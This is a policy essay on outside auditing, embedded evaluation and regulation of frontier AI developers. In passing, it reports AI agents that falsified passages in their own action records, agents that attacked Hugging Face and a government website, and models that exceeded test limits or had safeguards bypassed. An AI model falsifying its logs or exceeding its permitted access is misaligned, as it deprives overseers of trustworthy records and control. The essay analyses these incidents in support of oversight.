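The most detailed outside investigation of an AI incident so far concerned the July attack on Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), answers seven questions agreed in advance, such as what the agents were told to do and whether they hid their actions. The investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and received about 1,300 records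 of individual agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

OpenAI first supplied about 285 records, chosen by searching for signs of intrusion. The investigators objected that this set was incomplete and got a much larger one. To check whether the new set was complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the record of the agent that had written each. They concluded that they had records of the agents that wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages. Any auditor who has two sets of records that should match can use this method.

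The investigators couldn't run the main model involved because OpenAI had blocked access to it, and they had no direct access to the company's systems. The agreement also excluded from the investigation the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the breach, and whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

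Auditors of AI face two further problems that accountants don't. First, the records were so long that the investigators had to have AI agents do most of the reading, and those agents made mistakes. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and copies of that model had taken part in the message board of the agents under investigation. Second, the agents under investigation had experimented with falsifying their own records, and about 7% of the records contained small falsified passages. An auditor therefore needs logs that the model can't change.

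### Rules for reporting

Readers can compare these exercises only if evaluators report them in the same way. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) recommends ways to design valid tests of frontier models and is meant to inform future standards. Its recommendations are voluntary and come from a company whose own models evaluators test.

In October, METR proposed its own rules, including private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of redactions and limits on access. Its earlier pilot assessment of several developers shows why disclosure matters. Any company could withdraw partway through and could remove unpublished information about itself. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the evaluators mentioned a redaction only if they thought it highly relevant to their conclusions. A stricter standard would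 require every evaluator to list what it asked for, what the company refused, and who could change the text.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to place outside evaluators inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator can follow a model through training and ask about problems as they arise. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. One difference is that bank examiners have legal authority.

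Anthropic has gone further in keeping the promise. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by 15 October, six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can demand redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it had to remove.

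Anthropic has already redacted the embedded team's assessment of how fast its progress is accelerating. Because the redaction was disclosed, readers at least know that evidence is missing.

Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. The company is developing three tiers of access, and only evaluators in the upper two can publish without its approval. The lowest tier includes SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons.

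OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The table follows the terms quoted by thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months checking whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether it would notice | Can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
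| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Covers one run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Spend six weeks judging the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

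These projects are useful, but they fall well short of employee-level access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, notes that none of the assessors can read Slack, where OpenAI's staff message one another. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may interview, although assessors can ask to speak to others.

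Thezvi's most important objection is that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. An outsider could do much of this checking with existing records, and the dispute over the Preparedness Framework's wording shows why it is needed.

Employees may also hesitate to talk. OpenAI dismissed three people in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, an embedded evaluator will learn less if staff think they could lose their jobs for answering frankly.

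### Four levels of assurance

An audit by six people with access to internal systems deserves more confidence than one by a team that spent two weeks sending requests to a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show such differences. Miles Brundage and several co-authors work at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI).

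At level 1, the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. At level 2, they see more unpublished information, rely less on the company's word and examine risks across the whole company, including its internal use of models, its security and its decision-making. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

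Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. By their descriptions of the levels, METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol was probably level 1, and METR's team at Anthropic has much of the access that level 2 requires. The levels describe confidence in an audit's findings, not the safety of a model, so a level 4 audit could find with great confidence that a model is dangerous.

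Under one proposal, auditors would judge a company against its own safety policies, the law and the industry's best practices. Comparing it only with its own policies would reward companies that promise little.

### Checking a claim of 1 in 10,000

Suppose a developer claims that misuse failures happen less than once in 10,000 requests. The auditor first asks what counts as a failure and which requests the developer counts. If 1 in 1,000 requests is dangerous and the safeguards miss 5% of those, only 1 in 20,000 requests is a failure. The claim would be true, even though a criminal would get an answer once in every 20 tries. The auditor therefore asks the developer to show that its safeguards miss fewer than 1 in 10,000 *dangerous* requests.

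Next she asks for a list of every model version, product and customer group that the claim covers, with logs showing which safeguards were running and when. If 0.1% of dangerous requests arrive through a product with no filter, and the model answers them, the failure rate is at least 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit. Testing the filter would not reveal this.

The reviewer then asks for the developer's own test results, with every prompt, answer and grade, including runs that the staff abandoned. To support a claim that the model fails less than once in 10,000 trials, the developer needs about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. Software will have graded most of the answers, so the reviewer tests it by mixing in 200 answers that experts consider dangerous. If the software recognises only half of them, 30,000 trials with no recorded failure support a limit of only 1 in 5,000.

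She then attacks the system herself with new requests and long conversations, using accounts that the developer's staff can't distinguish from customers' accounts. If the claim is true and her attempts are independent and typical of those it covers, she has about a 1% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. One success is therefore strong evidence against the claim, though 100 failures do little to confirm it.

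Finally, the auditor asks for real traffic, including conversations that the monitors passed as harmless, since the missed cases are among them. With the figures above, a missed dangerous request occurs once in 10 million, so reading conversations at random would almost never find one. She needs a second monitor, built by someone else, to pick out suspicious conversations. Even METR's team at Anthropic has no access to customer data, so an auditor with the same rights couldn't do this check. She could refute the claim, or report that it held in tests, but she couldn't confirm it for actual use.

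### Money and independence

Companies choose their evaluators and sometimes pay them. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic funds the evaluation work of Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, and Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

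Refusing payment helps but doesn't make an evaluator fully independent, because an evaluator that needs to be invited back still has a reason to be polite. METR took no fee for its work at OpenAI, though it used about $400,000 in free computing credits. Wijk and colleagues also disclose that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions.

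Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also want other ways of paying auditors. For example, developers could pay into a common fund and a separate body could assign auditors, so that companies would neither choose nor directly pay them. Auditors can also be funded by donations. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, but a whole profession can't rely on donations.

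### Secrets and secure tests

Information that reveals a model's risks, such as how a company trained it, can also be a trade secret. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to a few auditors on the company's premises. The board, and in some cases a regulator, would get the full report, while the public would get a summary. This protects secrets better than withholding the material from auditors, but the public has to trust the people who read the full report.

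Evaluators are also targets for thieves. In 2026, attackers stole a METR access key for public models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), its staff log in with physical security keys and can read only the transcripts of models they have permission to see. Evaluators also need to contain the models they test. In August, OpenAI (2026) reported that models had gone beyond the intended limits in tests run by two outside partners.

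The tests also have to stay secret. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that companies hand their private tests to outside bodies, which would run them on many companies' models and publish only the results. This would also show whether one company's test is easier than another's.

### Too few auditors, and models that keep changing

A handful of small organisations do most of this work, and METR is involved at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues recommend accrediting auditors by speciality and letting firms combine their expertise. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees the accountants of American public companies. Strict entry requirements would worsen the shortage of auditors at first, so such a body might begin by accrediting people for narrow tasks such as testing identity checks.

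Models change faster than auditors can publish. Anthropic's August report described the situation as of 15 July. METR's review of the report's section on automated research appeared on 5 November, nearly four months after that date, and Anthropic had released a newer model by then. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and to withdraw the finding automatically when those conditions change.

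The auditor's finding on the 1 in 10,000 claim could lapse whenever the developer changed the model or its filters or admitted a new group of customers. A company that adjusts its filters every week couldn't wait for a new audit each time, so the auditor would need to run an automatic test after every change and do a full review only when the results changed or a serious incident occurred.

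## Which laws and standards bodies could make targets common?

An auditor can confirm that a model fails less than once in 10,000 trials but can't tell a customer whether that is safe enough. Someone with authority over several developers has to set the limit, and no American or European law in force at the end of 2026 does so. The European Union's code of practice calls for developers to set their own measurable limits. California mainly requires them to publish whatever they have chosen and keep to it. Several bills, and a body the companies are planning, could go further.

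### The European Union's risk tiers

The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. It adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must test such a model, assess and reduce its severe risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. The act doesn't set a maximum acceptable level of risk.

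Under the code of practice, a signatory must define measurable tiers for each severe risk, based on what a model can do. At least one tier must lie beyond the present model's abilities, so that the company decides in advance which further abilities would raise concern. The signatory then explains how it uses the tiers to judge whether a risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for error. If the risk is unacceptable, the signatory may not go ahead. Where tiers don't suit a risk, it can define other acceptance criteria.

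The code makes developers set measurable targets in a common form, but each developer chooses its own. Suppose one signatory starts a tier when a model completes a simulated network attack in 10% of attempts, and another starts the same tier at 50%. A model that succeeds in 30% of attempts would need stronger safeguards at the first company but not at the second. The common form is still useful because an official can see that the second company's threshold is five times as high and ask why.

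Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater.

The AI Act also gives the EU two ways to make the tiers common. Developers may rely on the code only until a harmonised European standard is available, and that standard could specify the tiers. The Commission could also issue its own common rules if it found the code inadequate. But signing is voluntary, and Meta declined when the code was published in July 2025. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but can try to show by other means that it meets them, so it may have no tiers to compare.

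### California penalises broken promises

California's SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company sets and assesses its thresholds for catastrophic risk, but the company chooses those thresholds itself. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the framework. A $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company covered and 0.002% for one with revenue of $50 billion.

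This design gives companies a reason to be vague. A developer that promises its model will answer fewer than 1 in 20 dangerous requests has broken its framework, and perhaps the law, if the model answers 1 in 15, while a rival that promises only "robust" filters probably hasn't, even if its model answers 1 in 5. A company can also relax its own limit if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

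Supporters of SB 53 see it mainly as a way to gather evidence. In *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that legislating too early may lock in ineffective rules, while waiting may leave people exposed. The law lets companies design their own precautions and lets officials verify what they claim. The researchers say that early decisions about which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports will shape the state's policy for years.

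Singer and colleagues don't think SB 53 is enough. They want California to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models, make sure it hears about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. Several contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in the result. One writer now works at Anthropic, another works at the state office that receives the incident reports, and an adviser works at OpenAI.

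Gathering evidence before setting limits is reasonable for a new technology, but the evidence has to be comparable. If five companies publish refusal rates from five different sets of questions, officials won't know whose filter is best. Even a disclosure law needs common tests and units, and California could require these long before it is ready to choose a limit.

SB 53 leaves room for shared standards because each framework must describe how the company incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. If a recognised body published a cyber target, every large developer would have to explain what it had done to adopt the target, though a developer could meet this requirement by saying it had done little.

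Two newer California laws regulate the people who check developers. SB 813 sets up a system of independent verification organisations to assess model safety, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with rules on their independence and transparency. Neither law sets a common limit for auditors to apply. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), Governor Gavin Newsom has ordered state agencies to fast-track both laws.

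On 18 November, Newsom's expert panel proposed changing this. It wants the state to set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and use. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that the state would also license auditors, perhaps assign them to companies, and have the power to order an emergency shutdown. Companies would have 48 hours to report a critical incident, down from 15 days. These are recommendations, and legislators can introduce bills from 7 December.

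In the same week, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. A court could eventually decide what precautions OpenAI should have taken, but it would do so only for that company and only after the damage was done. Other developers would have to guess how the ruling applied to them.

### Other states and Australia

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and largely follows California's law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. In the overview *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, the lawyer Tam writes that Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028, though a compliance audit can't make a weak commitment stronger. Connecticut's narrower law covers internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection.

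Australia announced on 10 November that it would legislate mandatory protections for every frontier AI company that wants to operate there. The same day, it released a review of how an OpenAI agent had got into a government health website. Companies would have to allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish frameworks and respond to updated standards, and a new regulator could impose "significant penalties". According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the government has given no start date and hasn't said which companies or models the law would cover. The plan could create common targets if the regulator writes limits into the updated standards.

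### Federal bills and a voluntary accord

The White House has preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), the accord covers internal controls and outside auditors but is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". It does not specify what the auditors should measure a company against.

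In Congress, the bill that has drawn the most attention is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it would place outside evaluators inside those companies. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the original text would stop states from adding obligations for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These obligations would reveal and check what a company does, so the bill seems unlikely to set a common limit for developers.

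Trahan is now rewriting the bill so that it overrides only weaker state laws. Her version would also add audits and disclosure for AI that helps to build its successors. She has published a summary but not the full text, and Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Another bipartisan group released an outline of a SAFE AI Act on 19 November. The bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, impose civil penalties, and give the government emergency authority over models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The sponsors are still asking experts for advice on the text. If companies still choose the thresholds in their frameworks, the bill will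 mostly extend California's approach to the whole country.

Senator Maria Cantwell's October proposal comes closest to a common target. It would require NIST to write and regularly update measurable, risk-based standards for systems that could cause catastrophic harm, with matching safeguards. No covered model could go on sale until an independent audit confirmed that it met the standards, according to Crowell & Moring's *Proposed AI Governance Framework* (2026).

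The unsigned November proposal for federal hazard levels, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, would also have the government write the standard. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, as bank examiners do, with full access to facilities and models. They would test during development whether a model's safeguards match its hazard level. But the proposal sets out penalties only under its heading on military and intelligence AI, where companies that conceal serious risks or recklessly ignore warnings could be liable. It doesn't specify what would happen to a company that failed an examination of an ordinary commercial model.

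These plans would require a lot from a very small agency. NIST's centre for testing AI models receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Former officials also said that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. If officials can soften a result before it is published, a government standard is not much more independent than a company's.

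The president opposes binding rules and could veto any federal law that contains them. After November's elections, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Wiblin thinks an AI bill could get them (*A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*). Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even if every Democrat voted in favour, 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to join them. Wiblin expects narrower measures, such as better protection of model weights, mandatory incident reports and "kill switches", to win bipartisan support more easily.

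### A brokerage regulator for AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. The firms fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, oversees it.

AI companies would likewise fund Hassabis's body, and the government would back it. Independent technical experts would hold most of its board seats. At first, developers would volunteer their models for tests up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and agents that try to get around their safeguards, and the body would update them quarterly, according to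 Business Standard. The body would exempt start-ups and universities whose models are not at the frontier.

A confrontation in June had shown why companies might want such a body. Days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US commerce secretary placed both under export controls because researchers at Amazon had got around one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that weaker rival models could do the same things, but it had to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. TechCentral reports that Anthropic restored access two weeks later, after a negotiation that the company said had no rules or protocol. With an agreed test and limit, officials could have checked whether the flaw was serious and whether the same rule should have applied to rival models. Hassabis's plan would make such decisions more predictable, but the government would keep its power to impose export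 controls.

The leaders of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan. Dario Amodei of Anthropic supported its direction but preferred a federal agency like the FAA, with legal power to block unsafe models. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, has pointed out that international bodies such as the Basel banking committee worked because countries faced consequences for ignoring them. Without penalties, he said, the outcome is only a suggestion.

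The standards body now being planned has less government involvement than Hassabis wanted. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) on their own, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They had hoped for federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Li adds in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the order stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia objected publicly, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

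SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, explain how companies should carry out their voluntary commitments, and certify auditors. It would also set the benchmarks for deciding which models need an evaluation. The companies had not yet settled whether it would run tests itself or who could join. Stan (2026) points out in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that they had not set out its enforcement powers either.

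This last gap weakens the comparison with FINRA. An American broker that deals with the public generally has to belong to FINRA, which can fine it or expel it from the business. A developer that disliked SAFA's rules could apparently leave.

The best first-hand evidence of SAFA's status is OpenAI's statement in September that the companies were working on a standards body, according to eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026). The launch was planned for the end of 2026 or early 2027, though some reports have described SAFA as already running.

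Its choice of advisers could create a conflict of interest. Li reports that Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, was a candidate for scientific adviser, though the companies had not yet approached everyone on the list. If she took the post, she would advise a body that certifies METR and its competitors, so she would need to stay out of decisions about certifying them.

International standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization have a longer record of getting rivals to agree. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), an Oxford memo, explains that these bodies work by consensus, draw on practices built up over decades, and revise their documents every few years. AI developers' frameworks change much faster. They could still standardise what changes least, such as hazard definitions, reporting formats and rules for counting failures, and leave test tasks and capability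 thresholds to a faster body.

### The designs compared

| Design | Who writes the target | Who pays for checks | Who can compel evidence | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Each developer, in a form the code prescribes | Developer for its own assessments, the EU for the Commission's | European Commission | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; restriction or withdrawal |
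| California's SB 53 | Each developer | Developer; no outside audit required | Attorney general, in an investigation or lawsuit | Up to $1 million per violation |
| White House Accord | Each developer | Not settled publicly | Nobody | No legal penalty |
| Hassabis's plan | Industry-funded body with a mostly independent board | AI companies | Nobody while it is voluntary | Later, no deployment in the United States |
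| SAFA, as planned | The companies' joint body | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced |
| Cantwell's proposal | NIST | Not stated | Independent auditors, before release | No release |
| November proposal | NIST and other federal agencies | Not stated | Federal examiners inside companies | Civil liability, mainly for defence AI |

The EU has the strongest powers over frontier developers today, but it lets companies set their own limits. The plans for someone else to set a common target are still proposals. Cantwell's has the clearest consequence, because a model that fails its audit would stay off the market.

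### The case for a common floor

A common floor is attractive mainly because it removes the penalty for caution. Suppose two companies are competing, a new safeguard delays a release by two months, and whichever company launches first takes $1 billion in sales from the other. A company that adds the safeguard alone loses the $1 billion. If both must add it, neither gains a lead. Anthropic cited much the same disadvantage of acting alone when it dropped its unconditional promise to hold back dangerous models.

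A coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the Senate in a September letter to let the government, not AI companies, write binding standards. The coalition argues that transparency will keep falling short without such standards because companies decide how much voluntary access to allow. It also wants states to keep the right to set stricter standards.

By contrast, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, thinks that each company should answer for the safety of its own products and that no public or private body should govern them all, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). This would work tolerably well for harms that a company can pay for, but badly for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, because the company can't lose more than it has and money can't compensate the people killed.

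### Weak floors and rigid ceilings

Companies that write their own minimum standard may set it at a level they already meet. If three developers' filters miss 2%, 4% and 5% of dangerous requests, a rule that all of them accept willingly will probably allow 5%. No developer would have to improve its filter, and the one at 2% could let its filter get worse. The rule would still prevent miss rates above 5% and give auditors a number to check, so a weak standard is better than none as long as someone can tighten it later.

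A weak federal rule would do more damage if states could not set stricter ones. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, wants one national standard because conflicting state rules burden companies, especially small ones. His group has estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure rests on the group's own assumptions and that most of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate covers state AI laws of every kind, so it is a poor measure of what safety rules for a few frontier developers would cost.

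Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objects to blocking state rules for even three years, which he calls "a lifetime in AI". Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wants Congress to match the strongest state protections (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The speed of change supports Fiefia's objection, because a federal limit that nobody could tighten before 2030 would probably apply to models its writers had not foreseen.

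If Congress sets a minimum standard that states may exceed, someone has to decide which state laws are more protective than the federal one. This is easy when both laws use the same measure, because a limit of 1% is stricter than a limit of 5%. A court would find it much harder to compare a federal duty to use "reasonable" safeguards with a state duty to hire an auditor. Measurable targets would therefore make it easier for state and federal rules to coexist.

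### Large firms and competition law

A standard can also protect the companies that write it from competition. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, co-wrote a paper that warns of capture and "regulatory moats", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). A $5 million audit would cost 0.01% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and 10% for one that earns $50 million. Exemptions for smaller developers solve most of this problem, but they help less with SAFA because its founders would help decide which rivals' models count as frontier models.

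In the early 1980s, a private American association was considering whether to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring in its building code. Makers of steel pipes recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the plastic ones, and won by 394 votes to 390. The US Supreme Court decided in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) that the steel makers were not immune from competition law just because governments routinely adopted the association's code. Developers of open-weight models could face a problem similar to that of the plastic pipe makers if SAFA's founders alone voted on the rules.

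Competition law also limits what cautious companies may agree to. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding to protect public safety. An agreement among AI companies to run the same test before release would be much easier to defend than an agreement to delay their products, because customers could still choose between the companies. A target that the government sets or closely supervises carries less legal risk than a private pact, which gives SAFA's founders a practical reason to seek the federal oversight they first wanted.

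### Developers outside the system

Hassabis wants his rules to apply to every frontier model regardless of origin, but TechCentral points out that he doesn't explain how an American body would get Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu to submit theirs. A country can make safety tests a condition of selling in its market, as the EU does and Australia plans to do. That works for a company that sells access through its own servers, but it is much less effective for a model whose weights are already online, because nobody can recall every copy.

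This limits what a floor can achieve, but it is a stronger argument against long waiting periods than against common tests. If a Chinese company is six months behind, an American company that spends 30 days on a test keeps most of its lead, and it may learn that its model needs better protection against theft. The tests would also help governments whose countries have no frontier developer. TechCentral observes that no African government would have a say in Hassabis's body, although its decisions would determine which models reach African markets. Those governments could still run the same published tests on any model, American or Chinese, before letting a hospital or bank rely on it.
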